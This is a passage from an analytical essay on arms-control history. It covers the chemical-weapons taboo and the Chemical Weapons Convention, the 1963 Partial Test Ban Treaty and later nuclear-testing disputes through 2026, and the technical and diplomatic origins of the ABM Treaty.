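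Richard Price, a political scientist, emphasises a taboo against gas. He and Tannenwald accept that leaders feared retaliation, but they ask why gas frightened them more than fire-bombing, which both sides used even though retaliation was certain. They argue that decades of treaties and public argument had set gas apart from other weapons. They also think the stigma kept armies from making gas a normal part of their equipment and training, which would explain much of the unpreparedness that historians cite as a separate cause.

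The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Against an enemy that cannot reply with gas | What officials' private papers should show |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | States use gas if it helps them | Worry about enemy stocks and exposed cities |
| Military culture | States use gas only if it suits how their forces like to fight | Officers resisting gas even when politicians want it |
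| Taboo | States hold back even when gas would help | Leaders rejecting useful attacks because of law, morality or public opinion |

The chemical attacks on Ethiopia and China best fit the view that fear of retaliation restrained states, because neither country could respond in kind. Price and Tannenwald reply that the taboo applied mainly between countries that regarded each other as civilised. Italy defended itself by saying that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. The two explanations are hard to separate here because the attackers looked down on the same countries that could not retaliate.

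The German invasion of the Soviet Union is a more useful case because Germany despised an enemy that could retaliate with gas. Hitler's forces ignored the laws of war there and let millions of prisoners die. The Soviet Union had large gas stocks, and in May 1942 Churchill warned that Britain would answer gas attacks on Soviet troops with gas attacks on Germany. Respect for a civilised opponent can hardly explain why Germany held back from using gas, except possibly in Crimean tunnels, where reports of its use are disputed and the defenders could not retaliate.

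The Pacific war is better evidence for the taboo. Japanese soldiers were dug into caves and tunnels, where gas would have been very effective, and Price and Tannenwald see no threat of retaliation in kind. President Franklin Roosevelt still promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first. But gas attacks on Japan might have provoked retaliation elsewhere, with gas attacks in Europe or more of them in China. In May 1945, after Roosevelt's death and Germany's surrender, General George Marshall raised the possibility of a limited use of gas against Japanese-held islands, so the taboo might not have survived a much longer war.

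British papers contain evidence for all three explanations. In 1940, Britain prepared to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed, which suggests that neither law nor disgust would have stopped Britain from using gas in an emergency. In July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate. Churchill gave way, complaining that he could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

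Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason gas was not used on European battlefields in the Second World War. The taboo against gas seems to have mattered more afterwards. For example, the United States did not use lethal gas in Korea or Vietnam, although it was much less worried about retaliation in kind there.

### Why the full ban took until 1993

After 1945 the Soviet Union and the United States built up large stocks of nerve agents. Gas still had a use in a possible war over Central Europe, because even an army with good masks slows down when its soldiers must fight in protective suits. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention left out chemical weapons for this reason. A ban would also have required inspectors, whom Moscow still refused to admit.

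Iraq's war with Iran exposed the weakness of the Geneva Protocol. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents from 1983 to 1988, and UN investigators confirmed chemical attacks as early as 1984. The Security Council responded with mild statements, partly because many governments did not want Iraq to lose. Price and Tannenwald note that Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of the war, and even then said it supported the general prohibition. On 16 March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, in Iraq itself, killing between 3,200 and 5,000 people.

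A change in Soviet policy did more than the shock of Halabja to make a treaty possible. Serious bargaining had begun before the attack. In 1984 the United States had proposed a treaty with very intrusive inspections, and in August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted inspections that a state could not refuse. Halabja then horrified the public in many countries, and 149 states met in Paris in January 1989 to reaffirm the Protocol and call for a complete ban.

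The end of the Cold War then reduced the military value of the stocks. In June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to cut each country's stocks to 5,000 tons. Their agreement never came into force, but it committed the two largest owners to destroying most of their stocks. Bush had wanted to keep a small reserve until every chemically armed state joined a ban. He dropped that demand in May 1991, soon after the United States defeated Iraq, a chemically armed enemy, without using chemical weapons.

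Lamberth and Scharre note that nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet no nuclear power has agreed to ban them. They attribute the difference to military value. Price and Tannenwald object that military establishments have often rated gas highly. Their objection is strong against the claim that gas was always useless, but weaker for 1991, when the war for which the superpowers had kept their gas had become much less likely. Some states still valued the weapons: several Arab governments refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention as long as Israel kept nuclear arms, and Egypt has still not signed.

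The chemical industry also helped make the treaty workable. American chemical companies had lobbied against the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s. By the late 1980s, their successors feared that a ban designed without them would expose trade secrets, and they did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. Industry experts advised the negotiators in Geneva, and companies opened their plants for trial inspections. At a 1989 conference in Canberra, industry representatives backed a complete ban. The industry also helped persuade the US Senate to approve the Convention in 1997, because its trade restrictions would have hurt companies in countries that did not join.

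### How inspection works

Each member must declare its chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian facilities that handle certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks the declarations. The Convention sorts the main chemicals into three lists:

- **Schedule 1** covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, in the wording of WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Sarin and mustard gas are examples. A country may keep no more than one tonne in total, for purposes such as medicine and testing protective equipment.
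- **Schedule 2** covers chemicals that could serve as weapons or ingredients for them but have modest civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into both ink and mustard gas.
- **Schedule 3** covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities. Phosgene, a weapon of the First World War, is also an ingredient of plastics.

Inspectors routinely visit facilities that handle chemicals on any of the three lists, most often where the risk is greatest, and some other chemical plants. The lists guide inspections but don't limit the ban, which covers any toxic chemical used to kill or harm. This includes chlorine, which is on none of the lists because water treatment depends on it.

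A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not, and the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment or limit access to some rooms, but it must then try to settle the inspectors' doubts in another way.

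No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal intelligence, would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and could face a demand for an inspection in return. The OPCW's staff cannot start any investigation themselves, as its Director-General reminded members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

Inspection has worked much better for weapons that governments admit to having. Inspectors watched the destruction of the declared stocks, and the OPCW (2023) puts the total destroyed since 1997 at 72,304.34 tonnes. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last munition, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023. Both countries missed the Convention's final deadline of 2012, mainly because burning or neutralising old munitions safely was slow and expensive.

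### Syria and the limits of shock

On 21 August 2013 Syrian government forces fired rockets filled with sarin into Ghouta, near Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. Price (2013) observed in *The World's Red Line* that the use of gas moved other governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties in the war had not. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and later handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

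A shocking attack had led to disarmament, though Syria joined under the threat of American airstrikes. In *Taboo or Not Taboo*, Price (2013) argued that the outcry had strengthened the taboo, and that even the denials helped, since both sides treated gas as something no legitimate government would admit to using. But the Syrian government was soon using chlorine as a weapon while denying it. It used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018, and the United States responded to both attacks with airstrikes.

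For more than a decade, inspectors could not confirm Syria's declaration. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let them search more widely. Syria originally declared 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) puts the number of places that may have played a part in the programme at over 100. Even a cooperative government could lose track of evidence. When inspectors reached a base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, Syrian officials told them the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier.

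In May 2026, Syrian teams working with the inspectors found more than 70 undeclared rockets and aerial bombs. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were the type that had hit Ghouta. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August, and *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reported the destruction of a first chemical missile in November.

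### Poisonings, tear gas and stigma

In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stocks, Russian agents tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England. They used Novichok, a type of nerve agent the Soviet Union had developed in secret. Skripal survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a discarded bottle of it. In 2019 the Convention's members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1. The following year someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok agent.

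Navalny survived that attack and died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments said laboratory tests showed he had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The OPCW's head replied that the Convention covers any such poisoning, whether the toxin comes from an animal or a laboratory. Russia denies responsibility for the poisonings.

The fighting in Ukraine is closer to what the negotiators of 1925 had in mind. The Convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Soldiers under a gas attack cannot easily tell which gas it is, and they may retaliate with a deadlier one. The OPCW has confirmed CS, a common tear gas, in several battlefield samples. Ukraine counts more than 14,000 Russian attacks with tear gas or other toxic chemicals since 2022, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya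 News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Western intelligence agencies say that Russian troops use the gas to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches and then shoot them. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War.

Russia denies all this and accuses Ukraine of using banned chemicals itself. In November 2026 Ukraine circulated a 79-page report on one attack in September 2024. Russia's envoy said the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Laboratories approved by the OPCW confirmed CS tear gas in the samples, but a chemical test cannot identify who dropped the grenade. The OPCW has standing authority to name attackers only in Syria, and its members would have to decide to extend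 that authority to Ukraine.

The denials suggest that the stigma still affects what governments will admit, but it has less effect on what they do. Syria used chemical weapons against people with little protection, Russian agents used them for murders they hoped to deny, and Russian troops have used them to drive soldiers out of trenches. In each case the weapons offered a particular advantage and the attacker expected limited punishment. No government has used nerve agents on the scale of the Iran–Iraq War since then, but the stigma is only one possible reason. Modern armies can protect themselves against gas, and their missiles and drones kill more reliably.

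## How did fear of fallout and nuclear war lead to the 1963 test ban?

No state has used nuclear weapons in war since August 1945, but nuclear tests have harmed people, some of them far from the explosion. By the late 1950s, parents in many countries were worried about radioactivity in their children's milk. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba. Less than a year later, they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also known as the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

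The 1963 test ban fits the shared-trauma explanation best of the five treaties. But it came nine years after the first major scare over fallout, and it let all three countries continue testing underground.

### Fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons (million tons of TNT), about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb and almost twice what the testers had expected. The fireball sucked up coral from the reef, and the wind carried the radioactive dust, or fallout, for hundreds of miles. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American papers, includes a military analysis from May 1954. The analysis found fallout "hazardous to human life" over some 5,000 square miles, roughly the land area of Connecticut.

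The dust fell on Marshall Islanders and on the 23 crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat. The whole crew fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. By the following summer more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

Other countries worried more about strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that behaves chemically like calcium. Rain washes it onto grass, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk absorb it into their bones and teeth. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure it. Their first results, published in 1961, showed that strontium-90 levels had risen in children born in the early 1950s.

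The amounts of fallout were small, and scientists disagreed about the harm. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested the bombs, denied that fallout was harming anyone, although its internal studies raised doubts. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study, which tentatively estimated that fallout from the 1950s killed more than 11,000 Americans.

Protest spread quickly. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling collected more than 9,000 scientists' signatures for a petition to the United Nations. A new American group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), ran newspaper advertisements against testing. In November 1961 thousands of women demonstrated in American cities under the name Women Strike for Peace.

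In US government papers, fallout appears mostly as a reputation problem. President Dwight Eisenhower complained to his advisers in May 1954, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." Four years later his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better warheads were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". The Soviet Union increased the pressure in March 1958 by announcing that it would stop testing. All three nuclear powers stopped that autumn after a last rush of tests.

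The pause lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union restarted testing during a crisis over Berlin. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who had calculated how many people fallout would kill, had asked Nikita Khrushchev that summer not to resume testing. Khrushchev told him to leave politics to the politicians. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever, despite the UN General Assembly's appeal not to.

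John F. Kennedy seems to have taken fallout more personally. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, recalled that when he told Kennedy that rain brings fallout down from the clouds, Kennedy looked out of the window and asked whether it was in the rain outside. But his experts warned him that the Soviet Union could take the overall lead in two or three years if the United States did not test in the atmosphere. He approved a new series of tests in April 1962. He also wanted one Nevada test moved to the end of the series, because photographers might get pictures of its mushroom cloud.

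The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, when alarm about fallout was near its peak. Fear of fallout had made testing embarrassing, but governments still tested when they thought they were falling behind.

### Why a full ban failed

Both sides said they wanted to end all nuclear tests, including those underground. In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to check such a ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT), and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But seismometers also pick up earthquakes, and a small earthquake can look much like a small bomb, so telling them apart might require a visit to the site.

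Within months, American officials decided that the scientists had been too optimistic. New data from underground tests in Nevada seemed to show that many more Soviet earthquakes would look like explosions. The Soviet delegates called this a diversion, and they were right to doubt the figures, because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had. The Air Force's work was so secret that the error took years to find.

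Edward Teller, the physicist who ran one of the two American weapons laboratories, also objected that a country could cheat by muffling an underground explosion so that distant instruments recorded a much smaller one. Teller wanted testing to continue regardless, but the problem he raised was real, and American officials were still working on it in 2026.

By 1962 better research had lowered the estimated number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests, and the two sides were arguing mainly over how many inspections to allow each year. The United States had at first asked for about 20. The Soviet Union had offered three, then withdrew the offer in late 1961 and insisted that each country rely on its own instruments. In December 1962 Khrushchev again accepted two or three inspections, along with some sealed automatic seismic stations, but the Americans wanted eight to ten.

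Khrushchev believed the Americans had misled him. He said their negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough, but Dean denied saying this. Norman Cousins, an American editor and a founder of SANE, visited Khrushchev as an unofficial go-between. Khrushchev complained to Cousins that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections and now looked foolish.

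In the last open offers, the West proposed seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union three. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote in a joint message to Khrushchev in the spring of 1963 that this gap "should not be impossible to resolve" (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*). A newspaper report that April described a further Western idea of about 30 inspections over seven years (Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). Kennedy had also privately authorised his negotiators to accept five a year, so the real gap may have been only two.

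Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number of inspections would have produced a treaty. The two sides had not agreed how an inspection would work, the Joint Chiefs opposed a full ban, and many senators thought even the official American position too soft. Khrushchev mainly objected to having any inspectors. He called them spies, with some reason, since Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

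### Cuba, China and the summer of 1963

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for nearly two weeks a clash at sea or over the island could have started a nuclear war. Khrushchev then agreed to withdraw the missiles, and in return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

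The crisis changed how the two leaders wrote to each other. Khrushchev made a new offer of inspections in a letter of 19 December. Kennedy (1963) replied that perhaps only those responsible for nuclear weapons "fully realize the awful devastation their use would bring". Both men had just felt this fear, which was more about the weapons than the enemy.

The Cuban missile crisis did not quickly bring agreement, however. Talks in January 1963 failed over the number of inspections, and in March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add any. Until late spring he also refused a treaty that exempted underground tests. The United States had offered such a treaty in 1959, in 1961 and again in August 1962, two months before the crisis. The crisis is therefore not needed to explain the American position, and the Soviet position did not change until more than half a year after it.

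On 10 June 1963 Kennedy gave a speech at American University in Washington that called for better relations with the Soviet Union and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Cousins had suggested the theme, and the speech used some of his wording. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he announced that he would accept a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

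By then China was close to building its own bomb, which gave both leaders a reason for a treaty that had little to do with fallout or Cuba. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he hoped a treaty would put pressure on Beijing, or at least isolate it. The Soviet Union was quarrelling bitterly with China, which had accused Khrushchev of giving in to the Americans over Cuba. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted to show up the Chinese as the only people refusing to cooperate on such an emotional subject. The Soviets also wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb.

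Fear of fallout made nuclear testing an emotional subject, which was probably its largest contribution to the treaty. It made a ban on atmospheric tests valuable in itself, and Khrushchev told the Western negotiators that such a ban would meet the demands of world opinion. The Cuban missile crisis explains the timing better than fallout does, but the Soviet quarrel with China explains at least as well why Khrushchev moved in July 1963 rather than in January.

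Leaving out underground tests also removed the need for inspectors. An explosion in the atmosphere produces a flash, a pressure wave and radioactive debris, which other countries can detect from outside the tester's borders with their own equipment. Later treaties would also rely on such equipment, known as national technical means. The negotiators in Moscow then needed only 12 days to agree on a treaty, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

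### The price of the treaty

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued in April 1963 that the United States could keep its lead in nuclear weapons only by testing energetically in every environment. If they had told the Senate so, the treaty would probably have failed. They agreed to support it on four conditions:

- an "aggressive" programme of underground tests;
- well-funded weapons laboratories;
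- readiness to resume atmospheric tests at short notice;
- better monitoring of other countries' nuclear activities.

Kennedy accepted all four. Staying ready to test in the atmosphere meant keeping ships, aircraft and staff on call until 1993, at a total cost of at least $1.6 billion. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Kennedy's advisers had never expected the treaty to do much military harm to the United States. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had told Kennedy in 1962 that a ban on atmospheric tests would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. At a White House meeting on 9 July 1963, Kennedy interrupted the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to say that such a ban was "to the advantage of the U.S."

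The two superpowers had carried out roughly 520 nuclear tests by the end of 1962. They carried out about 1,200 more, nearly all underground, before they stopped in the early 1990s.

The treaty did much more to reduce fallout. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963, at about 5 percent of the natural background, and has since fallen by more than 90 percent. It would have fallen faster if France and China had joined, but they called the treaty hypocritical and did not sign. Burr and Montford count 23 Chinese atmospheric tests from 1964 to 1980 and 50 French ones in the South Pacific.

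### An environmental measure or a first step?

Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success but also a "deeper failure", because it made underground testing routine and so helped both superpowers develop new weapons. McNamara made a similar point in the treaty's favor when he told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that it would keep American atomic technology permanently out of Soviet reach.

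The treaty may have delayed a full ban. Once testing moved underground, most people stopped worrying about it, and the protest groups shrank. Governments did not finish negotiating a comprehensive treaty until 1996.

Defenders of the treaty point to the agreements that followed it. In 1967 the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and in 1968 they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In February 1963, American arms-control officials had predicted that a test ban would do little by itself to stop the spread of the bomb but would make other measures against it more likely.

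The test ban's influence on later treaties is easier to see in their withdrawal clauses than in the order of events. To satisfy the Senate, Harriman obtained a clause that lets a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and all four of the later treaties compared here contain nearly the same words, and the United States invoked them when it left the ABM and INF treaties. The test ban came before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that does not prove it led to it. The United States and the Soviet Union had both feared the spread of nuclear weapons since the 1950s, and that fear could have produced the two treaties separately.

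As critics of the treaty point out, neither superpower gave up a warhead or stopped designing new ones. India joined the treaty in 1963 and was still able to test a nuclear device in 1974 without breaking it, because the test was underground. But the treaty showed both superpowers that they could make a nuclear agreement and keep it, which neither could take for granted in the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

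### The comprehensive ban and the threats to resume testing

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes its standard as "zero-yield", which means countries may experiment with warhead materials but may not set off a self-sustaining chain reaction of any size.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and nine of them have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

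Most countries have behaved as if the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty were in force. The last American nuclear test was in 1992. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and the most recent acknowledged test was North Korea's, in September 2017.

On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" because, he said, other countries were testing. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would check parts of the weapon without a nuclear explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025). Between the two statements, the United States cast the only vote against a yearly UN resolution supporting the test ban. On 5 November Vladimir Putin told his officials to draft proposals on whether Russia should prepare to test.

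American weapons scientists would gain less from new tests than their rivals would, because the United States has more data from past tests than any other country. Specialists quoted in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. McNamara made a similar argument in 1962, telling Kennedy that even a full ban would probably favour the country that was ahead.

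In February 2026 the United States went further and accused China of a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. China denies it. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), calls the data from international monitoring stations inconclusive. The stations work better than the negotiators of 1996 expected, but they can miss a very small explosion, or their data may not distinguish it from an earthquake. The treaty allows short-notice inspections to settle such doubts, but only once it is in force.

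The US alleges that China muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber, a kind of evasion Teller had warned about in 1958. On 30 September 2026, the US government set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise such a test. NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads, compares the method to a stealth aircraft, which looks smaller on radar than it is.

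By October 2026, amid concerns about an arms race, the Trump administration was also pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired in February with nothing to replace it. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms-control talks (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

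## Did missile defence have to reach a technical dead end before it was limited?

The 1963 test ban left both superpowers free to build missiles, and soon both were also building defences against each other's missiles. They gave up nearly all such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in effect agreeing to leave most of their own people exposed to nuclear attack.

Missile defence does not seem to have reached a technical dead end before it was limited, although technological stalemate is the usual explanation. On that account, an attacker could defeat any missile defence by adding more missiles, so neither side expected to gain by building one. But American interceptors had hit most of their targets in tests, and the case against them rested on cost and on how the Soviet Union would respond. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also banned defences that no country had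 built, such as interceptors in space, which the two governments would have had little reason to do if they had thought missile defence was hopeless.

### Interceptors, decoys and radars

A long-range missile releases its warhead in space, and the warhead reaches its target about half an hour after launch. Nike-X, the system the United States was developing in 1966, would have had two chances to stop it. Radars would track the warhead and guide a long-range interceptor, Olympia (later renamed Spartan), which would destroy it in space with X-rays from a nuclear explosion. Sprint, a smaller nuclear-armed interceptor that could climb 80,000 feet in ten seconds, would attack whatever got through.

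McNamara, still defense secretary, described the system's weaknesses in a draft memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966). Decoys could fool it, because space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon shaped like a warhead travels just as a warhead does. The Sprint interceptor could wait until the atmosphere had slowed the simplest decoys, but then it had only seconds to act. An attacker could also overwhelm the defence by sending more objects than it had interceptors, or more than its computers could handle.

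The radars were also vulnerable because they were large and could not move, and the interceptors were nearly useless without them. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere creates a region that radar cannot penetrate, and the defender's own interceptors could cause this "blackout". The United States had run few tests at those heights, and the 1963 treaty banned more.

Intercepting a single missile was easier than stopping a mass attack. Nike-Zeus, the predecessor of Nike-X, had intercepted long-range missiles over the Pacific in 10 of 14 attempts, but no test had come close to simulating a mass attack.

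### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount an attacker must spend to cancel a defence, divided by the cost of the defence. If the ratio is below one, the attacker can cancel each improvement for less than the defender paid for it.

The larger of two versions of Nike-X that McNamara considered would have had 8,500 interceptors and cost $17.6 billion to build, or about $2 million per interceptor, including its share of the radars and nuclear warheads. If the defender fires two interceptors at each incoming object in case one misses, and the attacker can add a warhead or a convincing decoy to an existing missile for $1 million, the defender must spend about $4 million to counter each $1 million the attacker spends.

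- The defender buys 100 more interceptors for $200 million, enough to stop 50 more objects.
- The attacker adds 50 objects for $50 million, and as many get through as before.
- The cost-exchange ratio is 50/200, or 0.25. The attacker has cancelled each $2 million interceptor for $500,000.

The result depends on the assumptions. If the attacker had to build a new $5 million missile for each added warhead, the 50 objects would cost $250 million, and the ratio would be 1.25 in the defender's favour. However, the attacker also chooses where to strike. Sprint had a range of only about 25 miles, so the interceptors around Boston could not protect Chicago.

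McNamara's own estimates varied in the same way. The amount the Soviet Union would have to spend on new mobile missiles to offset an American defence depended on how many Americans Soviet leaders thought they must be able to kill in retaliation to deter an attack. If the number was 22 million, the Soviet Union would have to spend 25 cents for every dollar the United States spent. At 44 million it would have to spend a dollar, and at 66 million about $1.67. McNamara thought the Soviet Union could offset the defence for much less by putting several warheads and decoys on its existing missiles.

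The memorandum estimated that a Soviet first strike in 1976 would kill about 100 million Americans. The heavier Nike-X would reduce this to 10 million if the Soviet Union did not respond to the deployment, but only to 60–75 million if it did. That would still have saved at least 25 million people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that saving some lives justified the expense. McNamara replied that the Soviet Union would add enough weapons to overwhelm the defence, leaving the United States with no real protection for the billions it had spent.

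### From Glassboro to the Soviet reversal

Soviet leaders at first found this argument repellent. In talks with the British government in London in February 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, called the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy looked for the cheapest way to kill people, according to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). But he accepted that a defence on one side encouraged new offensive weapons on the other, and that defences were very expensive.

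On 23 June 1967, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, McNamara urged Kosygin to accept limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* records that Kosygin took this as a plan to stop defences while the offensive race went on. That afternoon Kosygin said he was still shocked by an earlier speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper. Two days later he insisted on discussing the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East first.

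Kosygin had a point when he warned in London that money saved on defences would go into offensive weapons. The superpowers added thousands of warheads in the 1970s, after failing to limit missiles with multiple warheads.

The Soviet ambassador to Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later told his American counterpart, Llewellyn Thompson, that the large audience at Glassboro had inhibited McNamara. In a letter of 4 August 1967, held in the National Security Archive, Thompson also reported signs of a long debate inside the Soviet government. Dobrynin complained that a diplomat could not answer the technical arguments made by opponents of an agreement. Thompson thought these opponents were the Soviet military.

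The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) that an "epistemic community" took the case for limiting missile defence into the American government and then to Moscow. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share technical knowledge and a view of what governments should do with it. This one included physicists, presidential science advisers and strategists such as Schelling and Halperin.

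Scientists had good access in Washington. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists the then science adviser and three of his predecessors among those who met President Johnson to discuss missile defence. Herbert York, a physicist who was also there, later recalled that none of the scientists supported a defence against a Soviet attack.

American and Soviet scientists also met at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings on nuclear dangers. At one in India in 1964, two American physicists argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The Soviet participants were unconvinced, but opinions later changed. The National Security Archive holds an agenda, proposed by the Soviet side for a US–Soviet meeting, that included ways of reducing missile defences and "keeping them thin". In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, the bomb designer who had opposed new tests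 in 1961, wrote to the Soviet leadership supporting a joint halt to missile defence.

Sakharov's letter does not show how much he learned from Americans. Soviet weapons designers also understood decoys and saturation, and could have reached the same conclusion from their own work. The scientists probably mattered most by helping each government see that the other might be sincere.

In September 1967, less than three months after Glassboro, McNamara said in a San Francisco speech that a heavy defence against Soviet missiles would fail because it would give the Soviet Union a strong motive to expand its offensive forces and offset the defence. He then announced that the United States would build a light system, soon named Sentinel, against China. Halperin (2011), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, calls this speech the most puzzling event in the story and looks for an explanation in bureaucratic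 and domestic politics. Johnson faced pressure from the Joint Chiefs and Congress, and a light system gave them part of what they wanted. A Rand Corporation expert quoted in Time saw the light system as something to trade in negotiations.

In June 1968 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that his government was ready to discuss limits on both offensive missiles and missile defences. The Soviet Union was catching up in missiles, so a freeze would no longer preserve an American lead. A broadcast that year, *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, attributed the change to Soviet confidence about catching up. The defence around Moscow was also disappointing, and the Soviet Union eventually built only 64 launchers there, half the number McNamara had thought possible. Sentinel may have added some urgency. The invasion of Czechoslovakia in August delayed the talks until November 1969.

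### Sentinel and Safeguard in Congress

Sentinel was unpopular at home. When the Army began choosing sites near cities such as Boston, Chicago and Seattle, residents objected to living near nuclear-armed interceptors. Defending only some cities would also have been hard to justify to the rest. According to the Office of the Historian, Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff predicted that opponents would see a thin system as "a foot in the door" and supporters would call it grossly inadequate.

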